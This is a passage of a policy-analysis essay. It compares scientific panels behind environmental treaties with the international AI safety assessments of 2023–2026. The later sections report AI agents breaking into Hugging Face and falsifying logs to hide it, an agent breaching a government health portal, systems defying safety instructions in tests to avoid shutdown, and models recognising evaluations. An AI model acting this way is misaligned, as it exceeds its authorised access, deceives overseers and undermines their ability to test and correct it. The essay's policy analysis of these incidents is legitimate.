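The negotiators had an International Panel of Experts on Desertification, with 15 or 16 members. The head of the secretariat appointed them in consultation with UN agencies, and they were free to act independently of governments. Corell, who gathered material at the negotiating sessions, found that the panel had only marginal influence.

The panel started work when the negotiations began, after governments had already defined the problem. At the first session, a panel member told delegates that they needed to redefine desertification. A delegate from a developing country discouraged this, and nobody seriously challenged the definition afterwards.

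The panel's working arrangements made matters worse. It met in Geneva about six weeks before each negotiating session, so delegates could not ask it questions as they arose, and the secretariat had to relay questions and answers. Two of the panel's reports reached the negotiators at the fourth session and another at the fifth, when the main arguments were about money and took place in private. By then, few delegates had time to read long scientific reports.

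Corell suggests that governments may have kept the panel weak on purpose. Some officials disliked the influence scientists had gained over the climate talks. Developing countries had reason to fear advice that stressed how much desertification varied from place to place, because it would have supported the Western argument that the problem was local and did not need a global convention. But we would also expect a hurried negotiation to produce a small panel that started late, and Corell cites no document or witness to show intent.

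She thinks the main institutional problem was that dryland researchers had no organised international network like the one behind the IPCC. This fits the history of the IPCC, which could build on years of scientific meetings and assessments. Independence from governments did not help the desertification experts, because they lacked both agreed findings and access to decision-makers.

Corell rejects the explanation that the science was too poor to be useful, arguing that researchers had studied desertification for decades. They knew a good deal about preventing damage in particular places, so they could have advised on practical measures. But they had not agreed on the cause or extent of the problem, and on those questions a better-designed panel might have told delegates mainly that scientists disagreed.

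Campaigning and development organisations influenced the desertification treaty more than the appointed scientists did. The treaty recommends national desertification funds, which these organisations had proposed, and encourages governments to involve local people in their action programmes. The funds are better evidence of the organisations' influence, because governments had agreed from the first session that local people should take part. Corell concludes that scholars should look for anyone with relevant knowledge, not only appointed scientists. This is a sensible correction to Haas, though the organisations were also asking for a role for themselves and for money to be channelled closer to the people they worked with.

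### Whether the agreement outran the evidence

The treaty's defenders can point out that the convention does not depend on the claim that deserts are advancing. Its definition of desertification includes both climate and human activity as causes, which most researchers could accept. It asks governments to write national programmes with the people who live on the land, which suits a problem that varies from place to place. Poor farmers whose soil is deteriorating need help whether 70% or 20% of the world's drylands are affected.

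This reply is persuasive about the treaty's text but less so about the case for a global treaty. Governments adopted the 70% figure in Agenda 21 and used it as evidence that the problem was worldwide. A much smaller figure would have made it easier for Western governments to insist on local projects. Of the cases considered so far, desertification is probably the clearest example of official agreement going beyond the evidence, at least on the extent of the problem. West Germany also acted on weak evidence about its forests, but it then paid for research that corrected the earlier findings. The desertification treaty could survive a similar correction because governments had wanted it largely for other reasons.

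The parties tried to strengthen the science after they had the treaty. The convention created a Committee on Science and Technology to advise them, with temporary panels chosen from a list of experts nominated by governments. The original panel's mandate ended in December 1994. Martello (2004), in *Expert Advice and Desertification Policy*, reports that governments added a Group of Experts after they came to doubt whether the scientific advice was effective or even relevant. She expected little from this reform because it ignored co-production. The convention has since acquired a science-policy interface, which *Science and policy to combat desertification* discusses.

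According to a summary on Land Portal, a website about land issues, many people who worked on desertification were puzzled that climate change attracted so much more public interest and political will. They concluded that they had underestimated the importance of scientific consensus, and turned to building up knowledge within the desertification convention. They may have been right that better science would help, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because climate change also threatened rich countries directly and desertification mostly did not.

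### Forests and Dimitrov's explanation

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation has compiled figures on the world's forests since the 1940s, so governments at Rio had far more regular information about forests than about degraded drylands. Yet the summit produced only a non-binding statement of principles on forests. Governments discussed forests at the UN for decades afterwards without concluding a global forest treaty. A 1983 agreement covers trade in tropical timber, and the conventions on climate and biodiversity cover some of what forests provide.

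Dimitrov argues that different kinds of knowledge have different effects. Even when scientists agree on how fast a resource is disappearing and why, governments may see no reason for a treaty. Treaties depend on reliable knowledge of the consequences across borders, because a government will accept limits on its own conduct in return for limits on others only if it knows that what others do affects it. On this view, governments learned a good deal about forests from the forest assessments, but not enough about how one country's losses harmed another.

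The main cases provide a rough test.

| Issue | Knowledge of the extent | Knowledge of effects across borders | Global or regional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Damage disputed in 1979 | Sulphur measured crossing borders | 1979 |
| Ozone | Size of the loss uncertain in 1987 | CFCs from any country reach a shared layer | 1985 and 1987 |
| Climate | Range of warming estimated | Greenhouse gases mix worldwide | 1992 |
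| Forests | Regular assessments | Effects on carbon and species known, size uncertain | None |
| Desertification | Disputed | Western governments thought the problem local | 1994 |

The first three rows support him, because governments knew that the pollution crossed borders even where the size of the damage was uncertain. Coral reefs also fit reasonably well, because a country that destroys its reefs mostly harms its own coast and fisheries.

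Governments signed a treaty on desertification although the rich ones thought the problem was local, which does not fit Dimitrov's claim. Desertification was not one of his cases, so it is a useful test. He could reply that the treaty was really about aid and required little of the countries that had resisted it. That defence is reasonable, but it limits his claim to treaties in which governments accept burdensome obligations towards each other. It would also exclude several of the framework conventions.

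Forests support his argument less well than they first appear to. By 1992 scientists knew that clearing forests releases carbon dioxide, which affects every country. The amount was uncertain, but so was the expected loss of ozone when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Unless the theory's defenders specify how certain the knowledge must be, they can call it insufficient whenever a treaty fails.

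Knowledge of cross-border effects may also matter less than Dimitrov expects, even when it is reliable. In the example of Southland and Northland, the polluter learned from it that a treaty offered little. A forest treaty has the same problem, because countries with large forests would bear most of the obligations while much of the benefit from the stored carbon would go to everyone else. Better evidence of that benefit would strengthen the demand for a treaty, but the forest countries still would not accept one unless somebody paid them. The Montreal Protocol had a fund for such payments from 1990.

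This explanation also applies to the bargain at Rio. Rich countries wanted a treaty whose obligations would fall mainly on countries with tropical forests, and African countries wanted one whose costs they hoped the rich would pay. But the division of costs does not explain why only one of the two treaties was agreed. Perhaps rich countries, though reluctant, could accept the desertification treaty without spending much, whereas even a weak forest treaty would have affected countries' control of their own land and timber.

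Dimitrov's distinction is still better than asking whether scientists agreed in general. Forest policy after Rio also gives his theory some support. As scientists learned more about the carbon in forests, governments addressed it through the climate regime, and the 2015 Paris Agreement encourages them to conserve forests as carbon stores. The effect that most clearly crosses borders therefore did attract international rules, though weak ones.

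### Two databases of regimes

Two groups of researchers coded many case histories as numerical data so that they could study more than a handful of cases. Edward Miles and colleagues published results from the Oslo-Seattle Project in 2002, and Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published results from the International Regimes Database in 2006. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares the two sets of results.

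The Oslo-Seattle Project covers 14 regimes, including those on acid rain, ozone and the Mediterranean. Two, on satellite telecommunications and nuclear weapons, are not about the environment. The researchers divided regimes into parts and periods, which gave them 44 cases, 37 of them usable. They wrote case studies and then scored each case on scales, such as one from 1 to 4 for how sharply the parties' interests conflicted.

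The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, including those on climate and desertification. According to the University of Giessen's project description, *International Regimes Database*, 46 experts scored the regimes. Most regimes had two experts who worked independently, usually one from political science and one from law. They followed each regime from its formation to 1998 and scored its parts separately, starting a new period after any major change. The ozone regime's Vienna Convention, for example, has one period from 1985 to 1990 and another from 1990 to 1998. The scores therefore show whether experts thought understanding had improved between periods, or was better for one part of a regime than another.

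The division produced 92 parts and periods. Two experts scored 80 of them and one expert scored the other 12, which gives 172 sets of scores. Most cases appear twice and many are stages of the same regime, so a statistical test that treats the 172 sets as independent will make the results look more certain than they are. For this reason, Breitmeier and colleagues advise caution in comparing statistical significance between the two datasets.

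### How the experts scored knowledge

Both projects recorded how well the problem was understood and how much the regime had improved knowledge of it. The 2011 article converts the scores to a scale from 0 (every case received the lowest mark) to 1 (every case received the highest).

| | Oslo-Seattle | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Understanding of the problem | 0.61 | 0.68 |
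| Improvement of knowledge | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Change in behaviour, or compliance | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Progress on the problem itself | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The figures for improved knowledge are average marks, so they do not mean that 82% or 78% of regimes improved knowledge. An average of 0.78 could come from top marks for most cases and the lowest mark for the rest, or from fairly good marks for nearly all. Still, experts in both projects judged that regimes had improved knowledge more than they had improved the problem itself. This is the best evidence across many treaties that regimes help to create shared knowledge, which is one half of the reverse claim, though much of the improvement could have come from better monitoring. In *Institutions, knowledge, and change*, Breitmeier (2006) used the database to study this effect, which scholars had until then mainly examined one regime at a time.

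Regimes dealing with poorly understood problems did worse on every measure in both projects. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that contributed more to knowledge also changed behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.59 after allowing for one other factor at a time. The corresponding figure for compliance in the International Regimes Database was only 0.28. When the researchers considered several factors together, the Oslo-Seattle link remained. In the International Regimes Database, a regime's contribution to knowledge was no longer clearly linked to compliance, although a poor understanding of the problem still was.

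The researchers also looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied success. A solid understanding of the problem appeared in every successful combination in the International Regimes Database and in all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data. It was never enough on its own. The Oslo-Seattle team put the odds of a significant change in behaviour at 19 to 1 for a capable regime with a well-understood problem and little conflict of interest, and at 1 to 8 for a weak regime with a poorly understood problem and sharp conflict.

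These results concern how well regimes work once they exist. They cannot show whether scientific consensus helped to create those regimes, because both databases contain only regimes that were formed. The International Regimes Database includes the tropical timber agreement, for example, but not the forest treaty that governments failed to conclude. The databases do include regimes that achieve very little, so researchers can at least compare strong regimes with weak ones.

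### What expert scores cannot show about cause

The experts recorded facts and also estimated how much of an improvement was due to the regime. In the International Regimes Database, states met or exceeded their obligations in 80 instances, and the experts thought the regime had a large causal effect in 52 of them. The Oslo-Seattle researchers had to compare what happened with what would have happened without the regime. These numbers summarise the conclusions of people who know the cases well, but calculations with them cannot test whether those conclusions are right.

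In his foreword to Levy, Young and Zürn's *The Study of International Regimes*, David Victor acknowledges that the planned database would include subjective evaluations. This was reasonable because no instrument can measure a treaty's effect. A second expert helps catch careless or eccentric scores, but two experts who have read the same histories may make the same mistake. An expert who knows that a regime succeeded may also remember the science as clearer than it seemed when governments signed.

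The ozone regime's first period in the database runs from 1985 to 1990. Knowledge clearly improved during these years, but the regime had not organised the research behind the most important findings. An expert who credited the regime because of the timing would be wrong about most of the improvement. The database has no scores for the years before a regime formed, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare with.

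The two projects also disagreed about power, the main rival to knowledge as an explanation. The International Regimes Database rated the states pushing for action as having the power advantage in 70% of cases, compared with 42% in the Oslo-Seattle Project. Part of the gap arises because the projects selected different regimes. But when they scored the same regime differently, the database rated the pushing states as stronger about 70% of the time. In the first round of analysis, regimes in which these states had the advantage tended to be more successful in the Oslo-Seattle data and less successful in the database.

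Breitmeier and colleagues partly resolve this contradiction by showing that power matters mainly when interests conflict. But the difference in scoring remains, and it also affects the results for knowledge. If experts misjudge which states had power, the effects of what powerful governments did may be wrongly attributed to knowledge.

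## Scientific panels on AI: who created them and what they have agreed

States have no global treaty on the dangers of the most capable AI systems, so researchers cannot yet study what caused one. But governments have commissioned two international assessments of AI since 2023, and the events are recent enough to trace by date. Knowing the outcome also cannot bias how people remember the science, because there is no outcome yet.

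### The International AI Safety Report

Governments warned that AI could be dangerous before they had jointly assessed the science. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. Britain provided the secretariat and chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

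Some scientists had already spoken out in May 2023, when Bengio, his fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it too. The statement may well have alarmed ministers, but it came only from people who chose to sign, so it did not establish what most researchers believed.

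On the sponsorship test, the choice of Bengio looks like the kind of selection Haas's critics describe. A government that wanted a summit on AI safety picked a chair who had publicly expressed fears about AI. The other arrangements spread control more widely. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts. Bengio and the writers decided the content, so no government could block a sentence as it can at the IPCC.

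Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and work without supervision. They also find that models more often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. But they describe wide disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the harm would be so great. Loss of control is Bengio's best-known worry, so this disagreement suggests that his chairmanship did not determine the report's conclusion.

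The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. Britain, China and the European Union were among the second edition's backers. The American change of position was the opposite of what Haas would expect, since the evidence of risk had grown in the intervening year. A change of president explains it better. The first edition appeared nine days after Donald Trump took office, but the Biden administration had already done the American part of the work.

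### How the UN chose its panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which states would discuss the panel's reports. Governments set up this political forum before the scientists had met, so the panel's findings cannot have been the reason for it.

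More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 places. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the members, with a limit of two per nationality. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate AI governance. The panel still has two American members, as well as two Chinese members.

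A panel chosen this way can claim to represent the world, unlike a group of experts picked by one government. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. The selection also gave much influence to Guterres, who wanted governments to agree on rules. When he presented the panel's first report on 1 July, he told governments "do not wait", according to an automatic transcript published by the UN.

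The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. In September the journalist Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

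The panel was not lenient toward the companies. It wrote that outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' goodwill for assurance that a system is safe, and that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. This is some evidence that the panel was independent of those donors, although a donor who wanted regulation might have welcomed the criticism.

The panel treated the UN more favorably. Its members are not allowed to prescribe policy, yet they called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, developers and scientists. They also wrote that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. Both ideas may be sound, but these passages would have pleased the UN, which appointed the panel, so they are poor evidence that the panel would contradict it.

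Bengio is also one of the panel's two elected co-chairs, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Robert Watson stayed silent on policy in the early years of the ozone assessments, but Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel. He said the panel itself must keep evidence separate from preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason. Under this arrangement, governments have to trust that one person can keep the two roles separate.

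### What the 40 members agreed on

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report four months later. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They decided what to include without a formal vote or government approval. According to Ressa, they built "toward the center", and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on".

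The report's disclaimer describes the content as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers therefore can't tell which findings all 40 members accept and which some of them doubt.

| Subject | What the panel reports as established | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Rapid progress, with no sign of slowing | How long the trend will last |
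| Control | No scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions; some systems broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown | How likely a catastrophe is |
| Biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them | How large the risk is, and under what conditions |
| Jobs | Relative employment of young Americans in exposed occupations fell by about 15%; Danish studies found almost no effect | The effect on whole economies |
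| Regulation | More than 40 types of instrument exist, but they are fragmented | Whether they work |

An AI *agent* is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a system can now finish a task that takes a person two hours, three more doublings would let it finish one that takes 16 hours, or about two working days. That would take 12 to 21 months. This assumes the trend continues, and Bengio said at the launch that researchers disagree about whether it will. Some expect a plateau, for which he saw no evidence, and others expect progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on AI.

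The statement on catastrophe is the most important for a future treaty but the least specific. The members wrote that the gap between improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Scientists who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 50% could both sign that sentence.

The UN report does not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report either. Bengio led both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims, including the one about developers' goodwill. The two reports share much of their evidence, whereas on acid rain, opposed British and Norwegian sponsors had reached the same conclusion. Scientists from 37 countries did accept the AI evidence, which lends it some support, and Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part.

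States discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026). This figure measures attendance and does not show whether the report changed any delegation's views. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

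### The Singapore Consensus

A third document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is narrower than either panel's report. It came out of a meeting that the Singapore government hosted in April 2025 for more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies, Chinese universities and national AI safety institutes. The participants published it the following month. Bengio helped to lead this work too.

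The participants agreed that researchers should study how to assess a system's risks, how to build systems that people can trust, and how to keep control of systems after release. The third area includes ways to monitor a system and to intervene when it misbehaves. The participants did not quantify the danger or propose limits on what companies may build.

This made agreement easier, because a researcher who thinks current methods are nearly safe enough and one who fears disaster can both want better tests. The participants also looked for work on which competitors could cooperate, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The result is good evidence that American and Chinese researchers see some of the same technical problems, but weak evidence that they agree about risk. People often recommend more research when they don't know how serious a problem is, as West Germany did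 with sulphur in the 1970s.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A panel can certify a consensus only if researchers already have one. The largest survey on severe risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In October 2023 they contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers, about 15%, replied. Different groups received differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

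| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the first row, but it would be odd to say they agree on 5%.

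The first and second rows also can't both be right. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't exceed the total. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But the higher figure for loss of control suggests that many answers depended on the wording rather than on a settled estimate.

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI researchers' answers on severe risk varied much more than scientists' estimates of global warming, which usually ranged from 1.5°C to 4.5°C. That range hardly changed for more than three decades after 1979. Because so few people replied, the survey may over-represent those with strong views, and respondents answered it before the incidents of 2026.

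They agreed much more about priorities. About 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. In a smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from not knowing the arguments rather than rejecting them.

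The surveys suggest that an official body could fairly certify a consensus that severe risk deserves serious attention and more research, but not a consensus on how probable that risk is. In 1987 chemists agreed that CFCs destroy ozone and argued about how much, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether the process some of them fear most would happen at all.

### What changed between February and December 2026

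| Date in 2026 | Scientists | Incidents | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Second International AI Safety Report | | The United States declines to back it and votes against the UN panel's membership |
| July | UN panel's preliminary report | AI agents break into Hugging Face | First Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| September | | | The United States and China announce a dialogue on AI |
| November | | | Bridgetown summit in Barbados |

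During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case resembles the measurements of sulphur over Norway in that a government could point to a system developed abroad and to its effect inside its own borders. On Dimitrov's account, treaties need this kind of knowledge.

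Researchers disagreed about the incidents. Afterwards, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He attributed the incidents to engineering failures and saw no existential risk in them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

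### Why Washington and Beijing agreed to talk

The American government is the one most likely to change its position. In February it rejected both international assessments, but on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, it announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments could not agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text used "AI".

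The incidents are a plausible cause. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled behaviour by agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. These examples are closer to the summer's break-ins than to the UN panel's concerns, which range from children's rights to neglected languages. But officials could have already planned the talks and then chosen their examples from the latest news.

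Trade and rivalry are another possible explanation. AI was one item in an eight-point agreement that also covered a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent had discussed both subjects with Chinese officials at a single meeting days earlier. Two leaders who wanted a successful summit may have needed something to sign, and an incident channel was a small commitment. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on air pollution in the 1970s for similar reasons. American and Chinese officials had also already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

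The evidence that the scientific panels influenced the September decision is weaker. The United States had voted against the UN panel, and no American official has publicly attributed the decision to the panel's report or to the International AI Safety Report. The government was also willing to intervene before the UN report appeared. At the report's launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had withdrawn access to two advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored it the previous night. American officials may still have learned from the same researchers in other ways, including through the companies that employ them.

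The change was also small. Trump had opposed new regulatory limits before the summit, and agreeing to exchange warnings did not require him to accept any. The White House text did not define an incident or name an agency to run the channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. China was still close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

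In November Bessent said the work had begun and the channel was still being set up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release. If they do, the dialogue could produce technical agreement that did not exist when the leaders created the dialogue, much as the European monitoring programme did for sulphur.

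China's position seems to have changed less. It had backed the February report, and before the summit it stressed that people should keep control of advanced systems. This weakens the case that the summer's events led China to decide to talk.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

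In his speech, Guterres cited recent technological outages, cyberattacks and warnings from leading AI developers about existential risks, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He may have thought these arguments would persuade governments. They probably didn't change his mind, because he had already asked for shared rules on 1 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

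Other leaders had made similar appeals. Gill said 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a French appeal (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026). Before attributing these signatures to science or to the incidents, a researcher would need to know which signatories had previously opposed such control, since many may have signed because they already supported it.

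At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to UN figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Much of that increase must reflect the spread of AI since 2017, so a count for 2025 would be more useful than the 2017 one for judging what the events of 2026 added.

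Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the Bridgetown appeal. Together they have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so a framework without them would leave out most of the systems it was meant to govern.

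## Choices in building a shared view of AI risk

The UN panel on AI has 40 members and a date for its next report, but governments settled little about how it should work. According to Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. So many of the choices researchers have debated since 2023 are still open, for this panel or a later one.

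### Experts or governments as members

Experts who serve in a personal capacity can report findings that governments dislike, but governments can easily ignore those findings. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but they can also weaken it.

Ho and colleagues (2023) considered a Commission on Frontier AI in their early proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The commission would build consensus among experts much as the IPCC does. They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers, and doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a consensus effectively. Climate science was an established discipline that could withstand political pressure, and they noted that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI, by contrast, was thin.

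*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. A year before the UN created its panel, the paper proposed two separate reports. States would help write a broad UN report over several years, and independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the most advanced systems. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues feared that a purely scientific UN panel would do neither job well, because it might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the political backing that comes from involving states.

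Governments then created roughly the panel this paper had warned against. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while governments were still negotiating. A council of 40 states would oversee 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and the council could amend the experts' report by a two-thirds vote.

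| Body or proposal | Governments' power over the text |
|---|---|
| IPCC | Any one government can hold up a sentence of the summary |
| UN committee on radiation | Governments comment on drafts but do not approve them |
| Morse and colleagues' proposal | 27 of 40 states can change a sentence, and any one can add a footnote of dissent |
| UN panel on AI | None |

At the IPCC, Stavins saw one or two countries get an example removed. This proposal would prevent that, but the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report, so 14 opponents could block its approval.

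The UN panel most resembles the radiation committee. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit.

Letting governments help choose the questions but not edit the answers is a reasonable middle course between the isolation of the AGGG and the bargaining at the IPCC. Governments could still keep a topic off the list, as some tried to do in Hangzhou, but they could not change a finding on a topic they had allowed.

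### Measurements first or conclusions first

The European monitoring programme is the best argument for starting with measurements, because even governments that opposed sulphur cuts supported it and later accepted its figures. The AI equivalents are incident reports, data on computing power, and model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind.

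Evaluations can mislead without shared methods, even when everyone is honest. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same set of hacking tasks. One allows a single attempt at each task and the other allows ten. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success, the first institute will report that the model can do about 20% of the tasks. The second will report about 89%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ministers who saw the two figures might think the scientists disagreed about the danger. Mediterranean laboratories needed blind comparisons for the same reason.

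WAM reported that at the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheap way to organise the work, in which national governments would collect most of the data and the UN would collate it, as the World Health Organization does for epidemic risks. This would require governments to be able to collect the data. At the Geneva dialogue in July, the Indian researcher Urvashi Aneja called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

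The case for agreeing on conclusions first is that measurement can replace action, as research did in West Germany in the 1970s. People also choose what to measure based on what they already think the danger is. An institute worried about criminals will test whether a model can help them hack, which reveals little about whether the model would deceive its own developers.

Some AI models can recognise an evaluation and may behave differently in it, a problem that sulphur measurements did not have. Incident reports and computing-power data are therefore a safer starting point, although somebody has to disclose them. If governments also set a date for acting on the measurements, like the regular reviews in the Montreal Protocol, they would find it harder to use the measurements as an excuse for delay.

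### Who pays and who holds the evidence

The UN panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, say that readers cannot check whether donors control the panel, but that the missing details are not evidence that they do. They want states to pool their contributions so that nobody can link one government's money to one finding. They also ask for published declarations of members' interests and a standing committee that can exclude members from topics on which they have a conflict. The UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline of Ahmed's article.

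Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Morse and colleagues would have barred them from the central committee. They would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, because company staff know more than anyone about what their systems can do. Company engineers gave the ozone regime useful advice, but by then their employers were competing to sell replacements for CFCs. AI developers have no obvious equivalent reason to welcome limits on their main product.

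Access to data is a harder problem than funding. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought developers had strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present risks "conservatively", which presumably means understating them.

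Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from companies and remove or combine sensitive details before passing it to scientists. Companies might share more this way, especially if the law protected them from penalties for what they disclosed. But if disclosure is voluntary, the intermediaries would receive only what companies choose to send.

The British research programme on acidified lakes, which industry paid for and scientific academies ran, suggests that who funds research matters less than who controls it. However, those scientists could visit the lakes themselves, whereas researchers who want to know how an unreleased model behaved in testing have to ask its developer.

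### Facts, severity or remedies

An assessment can stop at the facts, also estimate how serious the danger is, or go on to recommend what governments should do. Each addition makes the text more useful to ministers but harder for its authors to agree on.

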